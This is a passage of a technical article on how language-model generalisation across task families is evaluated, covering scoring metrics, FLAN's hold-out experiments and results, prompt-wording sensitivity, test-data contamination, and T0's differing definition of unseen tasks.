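# Evaluating whether language models generalise across task families: from FLAN's task clusters to the 48-task Flan-v2 benchmark

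## The task families, their scores and what "unseen" can mean

A language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of text continues. Researchers test such models on datasets, which are collections of examples that each pair an input with a reference answer. Hundreds of these datasets exist, and many require much the same work, so researchers group them into task families (some papers say clusters or categories). They then test whether training a model on some families makes it better at the rest.

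Generalising across task families matters in practice because people have to write or label the examples in each dataset. A model that improves only on the tasks it was trained on needs new labels for every new use, while one that carries skill from one family to another needs fewer, or none. Whether models are found to generalise in this way depends heavily on how their answers are scored and how much the test tasks differ from the training data.

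### Four families and their neighbours

In reading comprehension, the model receives a passage and a question about it. For example, the passage might be "The village library opens at nine on weekdays and stays shut on Sundays" and the question "When does the library open on Tuesdays?" The passage gives the answer, "nine".

Closed-book question answering gives the model no passage to read. To answer "Which river flows through Vienna?", the model has to produce "the Danube" from what it retained from earlier training.

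In natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is the sentence about the library, "The library is shut on Sundays" follows from it (entailment), "The library opens at noon on Mondays" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The library has a children's room" could be true or false (neither). Some datasets merge contradiction and neither into a single label, "not entailment".

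Paraphrase detection is a yes-or-no judgement on whether two sentences mean the same thing. For example, "The library stays shut on Sundays" is a paraphrase of "On Sundays the library does not open". "The library opens at nine on weekdays" entails "The library opens on weekdays", but they are not paraphrases because the second does not entail the first. Paraphrase is roughly entailment in both directions, so the two task families are closely related. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced Google's FLAN model, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) left the paraphrase datasets out of training when they tested inference, and left the inference datasets out when they tested paraphrase.

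The same collections usually include several more families, among them translation. Sentiment analysis labels a review as positive or negative. Commonsense reasoning picks the plausible cause or continuation of a situation from the options given. Coreference resolution finds the noun that a pronoun stands for. Struct-to-text turns a table or data record into a sentence.

How tasks are grouped into families is partly subjective, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge of their own grouping. They use twelve families, while Meta's *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 100. Studies also place the same dataset in different families. Wei and colleagues put OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, under reading comprehension and the similar ARC under closed-book question answering, whereas *CrossFit* (Ye, Lin and Ren, 2021) puts both under multiple-choice question answering.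 Whether a model has coped with a new family therefore always depends on which list of families is used.

### How an answer earns its score

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. For a task with a fixed set of labels, this is the same as accuracy. It is strict on free text, where "nine" and "at nine o'clock" are equally good answers to the library question, so evaluations on reading-comprehension datasets such as SQuAD often use F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference.

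When a task has a fixed set of labels, researchers can also compare the probabilities the model assigns to them and take the most likely label as its answer. Wei and colleagues point out that this can mislead when the model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, "it does" 20% and "no" 35%. Comparing only "yes" and "no" selects "no", although the two affirmative answers total 50%. They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt, to encourage the model to use one of those wordings.

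Translation and struct-to-text need a score that gives credit for partial matches. ROUGE-1 compares single words between output and reference, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. If the reference is "the café serves cheap Italian food" and the model writes "the café serves Italian food cheaply", five of six words match, so ROUGE-1 is 83. Three of five word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 60. An exact-match score would be zero. BLEU, the usual score for translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises output that is too short. Both are crude measures. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) required each of its language-understanding tasks to have a metric that agrees with human judgement, and some text-generation tasks failed because ROUGE and BLEU did not meet that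 requirement.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. Random guessing gets 33% on three-way inference, 50% on paraphrase detection, 25% on questions with four options and almost nothing on open questions like the one about Vienna. Many datasets have uneven label distributions, and on these a program that always gives the most common label does better than random guessing. The label shares in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) and a baseline in the SuperGLUE paper show this.

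| Dataset | Family | Random pick (%) | Always the commonest answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | inference, three labels | 33.3 | 48.4 |
| RTE | inference, two labels | 50.0 | 50.3 |
| BoolQ | reading comprehension, yes or no | 50.0 | 62.3 |
| QQP | paraphrase | 50.0 | 63 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 50.0 | 68 |

The last column changes how some results look. FLAN scored 69.1% on MRPC, a set of sentence pairs from news stories, without training on any paraphrase data. That is 19 points better than random guessing but about one point better than always answering "yes".

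Scores can also fall below the guessing level. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods of reusing skills from other tasks in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. On paraphrase detection, four of the seven scored between 40.5% and 44.0%, which is lower than guessing in the right form should score. A preference for the rarer label would produce such scores, as would replies in the wrong form, which exact match counts as errors.

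### One number for many tasks

Papers that test many tasks nearly always boil the results down to a macro average, the plain mean in which each task or family counts once. With K tasks and a score s for each,

M = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

If the units are families, each s is the mean over the datasets in that family. The formula doesn't weight datasets by size, so in GLUE, a test set of 146 sentence pairs counts as much as one of 391,000.

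The habit is older than the study of unseen families. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, known as decaNLP, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) recast ten tasks, from translation to writing database queries, as question answering and trained one model on all of them. Their main score, the decaScore, is the sum of the ten task scores. It runs from 0 to 1,000 and is ten times the macro average. Their best joint model reached 571.7. The scores of ten copies of the same network, each trained on one task, add up to 586.1, though the paper leaves that total blank because ten separate models are not one system. The two totals are similar, but joint training cut the translation score from 25.5 to 13.7 and raised the score for relation extraction, which pulls facts such as "X illustrated Y" out of text, from 15.6 to 34.7.

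GLUE, also from 2018, has nine tasks and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by macro average. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, against an estimated 87.1 for people, and SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks. SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally for lack of a "fair criterion" to do otherwise. That reason is candid but rather thin, given that *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how the suite became a general marker of progress for the field.

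Ye and colleagues object to averaging accuracy with ROUGE or BLEU because the scales differ, so they average relative gains instead. If earlier training lifts one task from 50 to 70 (a gain of 40%) and drops another from 40 to 30 (a loss of 25%), the average is +7.5%. This avoids mixing units but gives more weight to gains on tasks with low starting scores, because a rise from 5 to 10 counts as 100% and a rise from 80 to 85 as about 6%.

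All three suites supplied training data for their tasks, so their headline scores mostly measure how well a system handles new examples of tasks it was trained on. Testing stronger forms of generalisation required training on many tasks and leaving some out.

### Instruction tuning, templates and adapters

Instruction tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a mixture of tasks, each phrased as a request in ordinary language. Before this training, a model tends to continue a request as if it were the start of a story. When Wei and colleagues gave their untuned model, LaMDA-PT, the sentence "The dog runs" and asked for a French translation, the output was an English sentence saying that the dog runs after the cat. They then trained the model on examples from more than 60 datasets and named the result FLAN. The hope is that the model learns to follow instructions in general, including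 those for tasks not in the mixture.

A template is one wording of the instruction, with gaps that a program fills in from each example. Wei and colleagues wrote ten per dataset, up to three of which reverse the task, for instance by asking for a film review that fits a given sentiment. The wording affects accuracy. On RTE, a two-way inference dataset, FLAN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.9 points across templates. Wording also differs between collections. Iyer and colleagues show how the same question about cause and effect appears in four of them: one gives a long definition of the task and expects the answer "1", two give a short instruction and expect the full text of the right option, and one has no instruction.

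LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small add-on and leaves the model itself alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the fact that a neural network consists largely of matrices W that multiply an input x. They freeze W and add a correction:

h' = Wx + BAx

Here A reduces the input to r numbers, with r very small, and B expands them again. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only A and B. One such matrix in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4096 × 4096 entries, almost 17 million. With r = 6, as in the adapters that D Souza and colleagues use, A and B together have 49,152. An adapter for one task is a small file, and swapping it for another adapts the same base model to a different task.

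This difference affects which tests researchers have the compute to run. Instruction tuning trains one set of weights on all tasks, so withholding a family means retraining the whole model without it. Wei and colleagues trained a separate version of FLAN for each family they tested, and each version took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. With one adapter per task, researchers can withhold a task by leaving its file out of the pool.

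### Three strengths of generalisation

Iyer and colleagues distinguish three tests of generalisation. The easiest uses new examples of a task the model trained on. A harder one uses a task left out of training, though the model trained on other tasks from the same family. The hardest uses a family left out of training entirely.

Suppose three models each score 78% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%. The first trained on RTE's own training examples, so 78% is a poor result: T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, reaches 92.5% with supervised training. The second trained on several inference datasets but not on RTE. Its practice at inference carried over to sentences from a new source, though it may have learned little beyond what the labels mean and how to phrase them. The third trained on no inference data and had to rely on the instruction and its general training.

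FLAN scored 78.3% on RTE with the inference family held out, but the untuned LaMDA-PT already scored 73.3% with prompts in a style suited to an untuned model. Instruction tuning on other families therefore accounts for about five of the 28 points above chance, which is less than the spread between templates.

Ye and colleagues tested the same tasks under different hold-outs. They trained a model on a range of tasks, gave it a few examples of a new one, and measured the gain over a model that had only those few examples. On Race-High, a set of school reading exams, the gain was 26.7% when training and test tasks were split at random and 7.3% when all multiple-choice question answering was left out of training. The gain on QuoRef, a reading-comprehension set, fell from 25.5% to 12.3% when its family was withheld, while the gain on ARC rose from 1.3% to 6.5%. Some of the loss on Race-High and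 QuoRef may come from having fewer training tasks rather than from losing the family, because the random split had 120 training tasks and the other two had 29 and 42.

Tests with adapters usually fall in the middle. In what D Souza and colleagues call the cross-task setting, the model can't use the adapter trained on the tested task, but it can use adapters for related tasks. A model tested on one paraphrase dataset can therefore still use an adapter trained on another.

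Holding out a whole task family can still leave some of its source text in training. GLUE builds QNLI, an inference dataset, from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by pairing each question with each sentence from its passage and asking whether the sentence contains the answer. FLAN puts the two in different families, so a model trained without any inference data is still trained on the questions and passages from which QNLI was made. To guard against this, Iyer and colleagues search for text shared between training and test tasks, and remove one of the two tasks where the overlap gives an unfair advantage.

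## FLAN, 2021: holding out one family at a time

Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on task families it had never trained on. They removed one family from the training data, tuned the model on the rest, tested it on the missing family, and then repeated this with the next family. Average scores rose a lot in most families, but the gains varied widely between datasets. Within reading comprehension, one dataset's score rose by 57 points while another's barely changed.

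### The design

FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that had learned only to continue text. It was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve families. The last column of the table lists the other families they left out of tuning when they tested the family in that row.

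| Family | Datasets | Some members | Also left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 7 | RTE, CB, MNLI | paraphrase |
| Paraphrase detection | 4 | MRPC, QQP | inference |
| Reading comprehension | 5 | BoolQ, SQuAD | reading with commonsense |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | COPA, HellaSwag | reading with commonsense |
| Reading comprehension with commonsense | 2 | CosmosQA, ReCoRD | reading comprehension, commonsense |
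| Closed-book question answering | 3 | ARC, TriviaQA | none |
| Coreference resolution | 3 | Winogrande, WSC273 | none |
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | IMDB, SST-2 | none |
| Translation | 8 | English–French, English–German | none |
| Struct-to-text | 4 | WebNLG, CommonGen | none |
| Summarisation | 11 | XSum, AG News | not tested |
| Miscellaneous | 7 | grammar judgements, maths questions | not tested |

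The datasets differ greatly in size, so Wei and colleagues limited how much any one of them could contribute. They kept at most 30,000 training examples per dataset and sampled each dataset in proportion to its number of examples, with that number capped at 3,000. A dataset with 30,000 examples therefore appears in training as often as one with 3,000, while CB, with 200, appears a fifteenth as often. For each example, they picked one of the dataset's ten templates at random.

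"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" counts a dataset as unseen only if no dataset from any of its families was used in tuning. Each tested family has its own version of FLAN, so the model that scores 78.3% on RTE and the model that scores 80.2% on BoolQ have different weights. An average over families therefore describes a set of models, not a single system that someone could use.

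Removing only the tested family would leave closely related ones in the training mixture, such as paraphrase detection when the test is inference. Reading comprehension with commonsense overlaps with both the reading comprehension and commonsense families. In ReCoRD, the model reads a news story and chooses the name that fills a gap in a final sentence, so it must both use a passage and judge which continuation is plausible. With ReCoRD in the mixture, a gain on BoolQ or HellaSwag might come from training on a very similar task. Excluding the related families too makes the mixture smaller. Testing inference removes 11 of the 62 datasets, and so does testing reading comprehension with commonsense.

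Some datasets similar to the held-out ones remained in training. ARC and OpenbookQA sit in different families, so the model tested on OpenbookQA had trained on ARC's very similar questions. WNLI, an inference dataset, and WSC273, a coreference dataset, both come from the Winograd schemas, a collection of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, but the exclusion rule does not remove one family when the other is tested. Training on WNLI seems not to have inflated the WSC273 score, which did not rise. The overlap between ARC and OpenbookQA is more worrying, because OpenbookQA shows one of the largest gains in the study.

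Each main FLAN score is the mean over up to ten templates, which approximates what a user gets from an ordinary wording. Wei and colleagues also report the score of the template that did best on a small development set, usually 200 labelled examples kept separate from the test set. Untuned models respond badly to instructions, so Wei and colleagues tested LaMDA-PT with the prompts that suited GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, unchanged. The gap between LaMDA-PT and FLAN is the closest available measure of tuning's effect, though part of it may come from prompts that fitted GPT-3 better than LaMDA-PT.

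### Ahead of GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets

The paper's main result is that FLAN beats GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt for either model. This count uses the prompt template that scored best on the development set.

The results table gives a zero-shot GPT-3 score for 28 datasets. Dropping SST-2, DROP and SQuAD v2 reproduces the figures of 25 datasets with FLAN ahead on 20. GPT-3's "zero-shot" prompts for DROP and SQuAD v2 contained other questions about the same passage. With those three datasets dropped, FLAN is ahead on all 18 datasets from translation, inference, reading comprehension and closed-book question answering. The other seven test commonsense reasoning, coreference or reading comprehension with commonsense, and FLAN is ahead on only two of them, StoryCloze and Winogrande. It ties with GPT-3 on COPA at 91.0% and trails by 22 points on HellaSwag and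 18 on ReCoRD.

The choice of template barely affects the count. With the mean over templates, FLAN is ahead on 19 datasets, because its Winogrande score drops from 71.2% to 67.3%, below GPT-3's 70.2%. The choice of test questions changed the count by about as much. In the first version of the paper, Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on 11,313 TriviaQA questions and compared the result with GPT-3's score on a subset of 7,993, and FLAN lost. When they ran FLAN on the same subset, its mean score rose from 55.0% to 66.5%, above GPT-3's 64.3%, and the total became 20.

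GPT-3 also differs from FLAN in size and pretraining text, so FLAN may beat GPT-3 for reasons other than instruction tuning. The untuned LaMDA-PT was already ahead of zero-shot GPT-3 on six of the 20 datasets: the three rounds of ANLI (an inference dataset), RTE, BoolQ and ARC-easy. The clearest case is BoolQ, where FLAN scores 82.9% and GPT-3 60.5%, but LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0%. When GPT-3 gets worked examples in its prompt, FLAN is ahead on only ten datasets.

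### Question answering, dataset by dataset

The next table compares FLAN's mean over templates to LaMDA-PT's scores, first with no worked examples and then with a few (one to ten, as many as fitted). The scores are accuracy, exact match or F1. The means and gains are computed from the figures Wei and colleagues report.

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT, zero-shot | LaMDA-PT, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot | Gain over zero-shot | Gain over few-shot |
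|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading comprehension** | | | | | |
| BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.0 | 80.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| MultiRC | 60.0 | 59.6 | 74.5 | +14.5 | +14.9 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 10.3 | 21.9 | +18.1 | +11.6 |
| SQuAD v2 | 11.1 | 34.9 | 40.9 | +29.8 | +6.0 |
| OpenbookQA | 41.8 | 50.6 | 77.4 | +35.6 | +26.8 |
| SQuAD v1 | 22.7 | 50.2 | 79.5 | +56.8 | +29.3 |
| *Mean* | 36.7 | 47.6 | 62.4 | +25.7 | +14.8 |
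| **Closed-book question answering** | | | | | |
| ARC-easy | 76.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 |
| Natural Questions | 3.2 | 22.1 | 18.6 | +15.4 | −3.5 |
| ARC-challenge | 42.0 | 49.4 | 61.7 | +19.7 | +12.3 |
| TriviaQA (wiki) | 21.9 | 63.3 | 66.5 | +44.6 | +3.2 |
| *Mean* | 35.9 | 53.9 | 56.6 | +20.7 | +2.7 |

The mean gain of 25.7 points is a poor guide to how much training on other families improves reading, because no dataset in the family gained close to that amount and BoolQ gained nothing. BoolQ needs only a yes or a no, and LaMDA-PT already scored almost 19 points above what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The largest gain was on SQuAD v1, where the model has to write a short free-text answer.

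TriviaQA is also a free-text task, and its results suggest a reason. With ten worked examples and no tuning, LaMDA-PT rose from 21.9% to 63.3%, so it must already have held most of the answers and needed only to be shown what form they should take. Instruction tuning on other task families did much the same. The mean gain from tuning in closed-book question answering is 20.7 points over the zero-shot baseline but only 2.7 over the few-shot baseline, and on two of the four datasets the tuned model scores slightly below the few-shot baseline.

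OpenbookQA and ARC-challenge are different, since their gains mostly remain in the comparison with worked examples. There are at least three possible reasons: FLAN may be better at the questions, its prompts list the permitted options, and the training mixture used when testing on each dataset included the other. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

A family's mean also depends on which datasets it includes. Wei and colleagues used BoolQ, MultiRC and OpenbookQA for their reading comprehension chart. On those three, LaMDA-PT averages 60.9 and FLAN 77.4, a gain of 16.4 points, compared with 25.7 points on all six datasets.

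### The other families

The translation results resemble those for closed-book question answering. Zero-shot FLAN beats zero-shot LaMDA-PT by an average of 21 BLEU points over six language directions, but the gain disappears when LaMDA-PT gets a few worked examples. The worst case is English to Romanian, where FLAN scores 16.7 against 22.9 for LaMDA-PT with examples. Translation into English went much better than translation out of it, which Wei and colleagues attribute to pretraining text that was mostly English and a tokeniser built for English.

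Scores improved by 4 to 21 points on all ten test sets from the seven natural language inference datasets. These gains are the most consistent of any large family, but the final scores are often low. On SNLI, FLAN gets 43.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 54.7% for LaMDA-PT with five worked examples. Final scores are higher in sentiment analysis, where FLAN reaches 97.8% on Yelp reviews with no sentiment data in tuning. BERT-large, an older Google model trained on the task itself, gets 98.1%.

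FLAN scored about the same as LaMDA-PT on most of the seven commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution tasks. Wei and colleagues write that FLAN did better on three of them, but by their own averages it did better on four. Scores rose by 12.7 points on StoryCloze and 5.7 on DPR, a pronoun dataset, but by only 0.6 each on COPA and PIQA. Scores on HellaSwag, Winogrande and WSC273 each fell by a point or less.

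According to the paper, instructions add little here because these tasks ask for the best continuation of a sentence or paragraph, which a language model already learns in pretraining. This explanation fits HellaSwag but fits StoryCloze less well, since StoryCloze also asks for the next sentence of a story and gained almost 13 points.

Reading comprehension with commonsense has only two datasets, and it is the clearest case of a mean that describes neither. The score on CosmosQA rose 24.3 points, from 34.1% to 58.4%, while the score on ReCoRD fell 20 points, from 87.8% to 67.8%. The mean is a gain of about 2 points, which could be mistaken for no effect. The loss on ReCoRD is the largest in the study. It fits the explanation about continuations, because the task is to complete a sentence and LaMDA-PT did it very well untuned.

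### The wording of the prompt

Each FLAN score is an average over templates. On CB, the mean is 64.1% with a standard deviation of 14.7 points, and the template that did best on the development set scored 83.9%. A researcher who tried only one template could have reported anything from modestly above LaMDA-PT's 42.9% to nearly double it.

CB's scores vary partly because its test set has only 56 examples, so each one is worth 1.8 points. With a true accuracy of 64%, a sample that small would give a standard error of about 6 points even if the template were fixed. The spread of 14.7 points is more than double that, so the template's wording matters too.

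Sensitivity to template wording varied by family. Averaged over datasets, the standard deviation between templates was 6.2 points in inference and 4.9 in paraphrase detection, against about 2 in both question-answering families and just over 1 in commonsense reasoning and sentiment analysis. The typical gain from tuning in inference (9.9 points) is not much larger than the difference between two reasonable wordings.

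Adding worked examples made the results less variable. With seven examples, CB's mean rose to 82.6% and its standard deviation fell to 4.4. Wei and colleagues report that examples raised the mean score of every family, but scores fell on ANLI's first round (from 47.7% to 44.2%), MultiRC (from 74.5% to 69.2%), and WNLI (from 61.0% to 55.4%).

A small spread between templates does not mean that wording is harmless. Suppose two templates each get half of a dataset's questions right. If they succeed on the same half, the wording makes no difference. If they succeed on opposite halves, both still score 50%, yet every single answer depends on the wording. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured this with an interaction share:

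ρ = 1 − (gap between best and worst template over the dataset) / (mean gap between best and worst template on each example)

The two templates that succeed on opposite halves have a ρ of 1 − 0/1, or 100%. Sadrieh tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks were absent from training. The interaction share averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on ANLI. In the FLAN results, ANLI looks like one of the steadiest inference datasets, with a standard deviation between templates of only 1.3 to 1.4 points. Sadrieh's models are different and much smaller, so the ANLI interaction share may not carry over to FLAN, but it is a reason to doubt that ANLI's small spread means stability.

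Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. Sadrieh describes a study by Cao and colleagues in which the best and worst prompts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 45 points apart. The standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for that model than for the 7-billion version. Another study, by Mizrahi and colleagues, covered 20 models and 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing a prompt can change which model ranks higher.

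*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with the instruction either next to the question or ahead of the input. Moving the instruction ahead of the input lowered accuracy for all five models on both SST-2 and AG News, in some cases by tens of points. On MNLI, an inference dataset, the drop was clear for only two models. This is nearly the reverse of the FLAN pattern, where SST-2 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points and MNLI more than 6. Sensitivity to wording therefore depends on the model and on which features of the prompt the researchers vary, as well as on the dataset.

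### What the gains depend on

In the first of several further experiments to find out what produces the gains, Wei and colleagues held out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning together, and added the other families to the mixture one by one, largest first. They left out paraphrase and reading with commonsense because these are too close to the held-out families. The average score on the three held-out families was 49.9% after tuning on summarisation alone. Adding translation took it to 55.0%, reading comprehension to 59.3%, sentiment analysis to 59.2%, struct-to-text to 60.8% and coreference to 61.9%. Two more datasets brought it to 63.5%.

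The score was still rising at the end, which Wei and colleagues take as a sign that more families would help further. But the number of datasets also rose, from 11 to 39. In a companion experiment, they kept the seven families fixed and varied the number of datasets in each. Using more datasets per family improved the held-out scores by almost 10% on average, so some of the rise in the first experiment may come from the number of datasets. They also point out that adding families in a single fixed order doesn't show which family helped which. Later studies took up that question directly.

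Using one, four or ten templates per dataset made almost no difference. This surprised the researchers, because they had written ten to stop the model from fitting one wording too closely.

In their second experiment, Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on the same split and compared each with its untuned version. Tuning clearly improved the two largest models on the held-out tasks but made the three smaller ones worse. As a possible explanation, they suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They also cite work by Sanh and colleagues in which tuning did help an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. They concede that cross-validation, holding out different families in turn, would have been better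 than their single split.

A third experiment tested whether training on many tasks would work as well without instructions. One model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another saw a tag naming the task and dataset before each input. The first model was then tested with FLAN's instructions, and the second was tested both with those instructions and with the tags.

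| Tuned with | Tested with | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book QA | Translation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset tags | instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset tags | dataset tags | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

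FLAN's mean score is well ahead, although the mean mixes accuracy and F1 with BLEU. Inference is the one exception, where the model with dataset tags scored 60.2 against FLAN's 56.2. Nearly all of this gap comes from a few dozen test examples in CB, where the tagged model scored 83.9% and FLAN scored 64.1%. The inference score averages five test sets, so if the tagged model had also scored 64.1% on CB, its average would have matched FLAN's 56.2.

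Wei and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, in which the model's weights stay frozen and training adjusts a short sequence of numbers placed before the input. For each SuperGLUE task, they started from a FLAN model that had not been trained on that task's family. With only 32 training examples, FLAN reached 83.0% on RTE, while LaMDA-PT reached 52.4%, close to guessing. With the full training set the gap narrowed, with FLAN at 91.7% and LaMDA-PT at 82.0%. Tuning on other families helped the model adapt to a new one with fewer examples, a benefit that zero-shot scores do not measure.

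### Subjective families and test data in the pretraining text

Wei and colleagues name two weaknesses that affect the evaluation. One is that the grouping of datasets into families is subjective. They list AG News under summarisation, for example, whereas *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* treats it as a classification task like SST-2. If AG News is a classification task, then every FLAN model, including the one tested on sentiment, had some training in sorting short texts into categories.

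The other weakness is contamination. LaMDA-PT's pretraining data includes a large amount of web text, which may contain copies of the test questions. A model trained on a question and its answer could answer it correctly from memory.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" checks for possible leakage by flagging any test example that shares a run of about 13 words with the pretraining text, then comparing FLAN's score on the remaining clean examples with its score on the whole set. Some datasets overlapped almost completely, with only 0.6% of DROP, 0.9% of SQuAD v2 and 1.4% of ANLI's first round clean. But nearly all the matches were in the passages. In SQuAD v2, both the question and the answer appeared in the pretraining text for just 5 of 11,153 examples. ANLI's first two rounds take their passages from Wikipedia, and having seen a passage does not reveal whether a newly written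 hypothesis follows from it.

Scores on most of the other datasets were about the same on clean examples as overall. On OpenbookQA, where 85% of the test examples were clean, the score was 74.8% on those examples and 74.6% overall. On ARC-challenge, the clean score was slightly higher. Wei and colleagues single out ReCoRD and PIQA, where the clean score was more than 1% lower in relative terms, but conclude that overlap did not substantially affect the results.

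The check is weaker than it looks for those two datasets. It used one template per dataset, and some scores were far below the main results. The model scored 4.6% on ReCoRD, against 67.8%, and 23.7% on PIQA, against 80.9%, although guessing on PIQA gives 50%. The paper describes the differences as slight. Scores this low suggest that answers were graded differently in the check than in the main evaluation, and a drop from 4.6% to 4.5% is little evidence either way about memorised answers.

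Searching for exact runs of words also produces false alarms on common phrases, as Wei and colleagues note, and misses reworded questions, as *BenchMarker* (2026) points out. In *BenchMarker*'s tests, searching large text collections for a question's exact wording was significantly less accurate at spotting leaked multiple-choice questions than using a web search engine and judging the near matches.

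Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched far more text with a stricter rule. They split each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and called the item dirty if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The Pile is a training corpus with text up to 2020, and DCLM-baseline is a larger one with text up to 2022.

| Dataset | Dirty in the Pile (%) | Dirty in DCLM-baseline (%) |
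|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy | 1.5 | 32.3 |
| ARC-challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| OpenbookQA | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Winogrande | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The SQuAD matches are with the passage, as in Wei and colleagues' check, but the ARC and OpenbookQA matches are with the question, which is more serious. Xu and colleagues found that 82.6% of all the dirty items they identified in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer.

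*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found much less overlap, flagging only 161 of 36,934 test items in DCLM, including 8 from ARC-easy and 2 from ARC-challenge. The most likely reason for the difference is that its audit scanned samples of up to a million documents per corpus, while Xu and colleagues searched all of DCLM-baseline, about 17 terabytes. BoolQ overlapped more with the corpora, but the audit found that the matches were in the passages and did not give away the answers. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in DROP and SQuAD v2.

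LaMDA-PT was not trained on DCLM-baseline, so these contamination rates do not apply directly to FLAN. They matter more for later models tested on the same questions. Contamination is also a smaller threat to FLAN's gains over LaMDA-PT than to the scores themselves, because the two models share the same pretraining and a memorised answer can raise both scores. It could still inflate the gains if a model produced a memorised answer only after tuning. The jump on TriviaQA suggests how this could happen, since it shows that tuning can bring out knowledge the untuned model rarely put into a usable form.

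## T0, Super-NaturalInstructions and OPT-IML: other ways to define an unseen task

FLAN counts a task as unseen when tuning included neither its family nor the families closest to it. Three other collections, from 2021 and 2022, define unseen tasks differently. T0 leaves out four families at once and trains a single model. Super-NaturalInstructions leaves out twelve narrower families and puts two worked examples in each test prompt. OPT-IML Bench tests one model on families it never saw, on new tasks from familiar families, and on new examples of familiar tasks. Researchers often compare the resulting scores, so the differences between the splits matter as much as those between the models.

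### T0: four families held out at once

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) asked whether training on many tasks would let a fairly small model handle new kinds of task. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 that had received some extra training in continuing text, and named the result T0.

T0's templates came from 36 people at 24 institutions who responded to an open call. Their collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Contributors were free to be inventive, and in one template for QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, a site administrator asks whether two posts can be merged.

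Sanh and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve families, the same totals as FLAN but with different members. They grouped question-answering datasets by the form of the answer because they could find no agreed boundary around "commonsense" as a skill. In their appendix, they argue for placing ARC under multiple-choice question answering, but their list of datasets has it under closed-book question answering.

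T0 was trained on 39 datasets from eight families: multiple-choice, extractive and closed-book question answering, sentiment analysis, summarisation, topic classification, struct-to-text and paraphrase detection. The four held-out families were natural language inference, coreference resolution, sentence completion, and word sense disambiguation, in which the model decides whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The training mixture also left out every dataset GPT-3's developers had used for testing, to keep the comparison fair.

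T0 was therefore trained on paraphrase data and tested on inference, which FLAN's rule forbids. Sanh and colleagues defend this by arguing that entailment runs in one direction and paraphrase in both. One of them read through ANLI and RTE and found that almost none of the entailment examples were also paraphrases. They also cite an experiment in which training on QQP before RTE gave worse results than training on RTE alone.

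The argument from direction has some force, since a model that treated entailment as paraphrase would wrongly reject most of the entailments in RTE. The QQP experiment is weaker evidence, because its model was then trained on RTE itself, whereas T0 never sees an inference example. Practice at judging how two sentences relate might help T0 a good deal. A version of T0 trained without the three paraphrase datasets would have shown whether it does, but the paper doesn't report one.

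T0 held out sentence completion because it was possibly too close to natural language inference. FLAN trained on three sentence completion datasets, COPA, HellaSwag and StoryCloze, when it tested inference. T0, in turn, trained on another task family that FLAN considered too close to inference.

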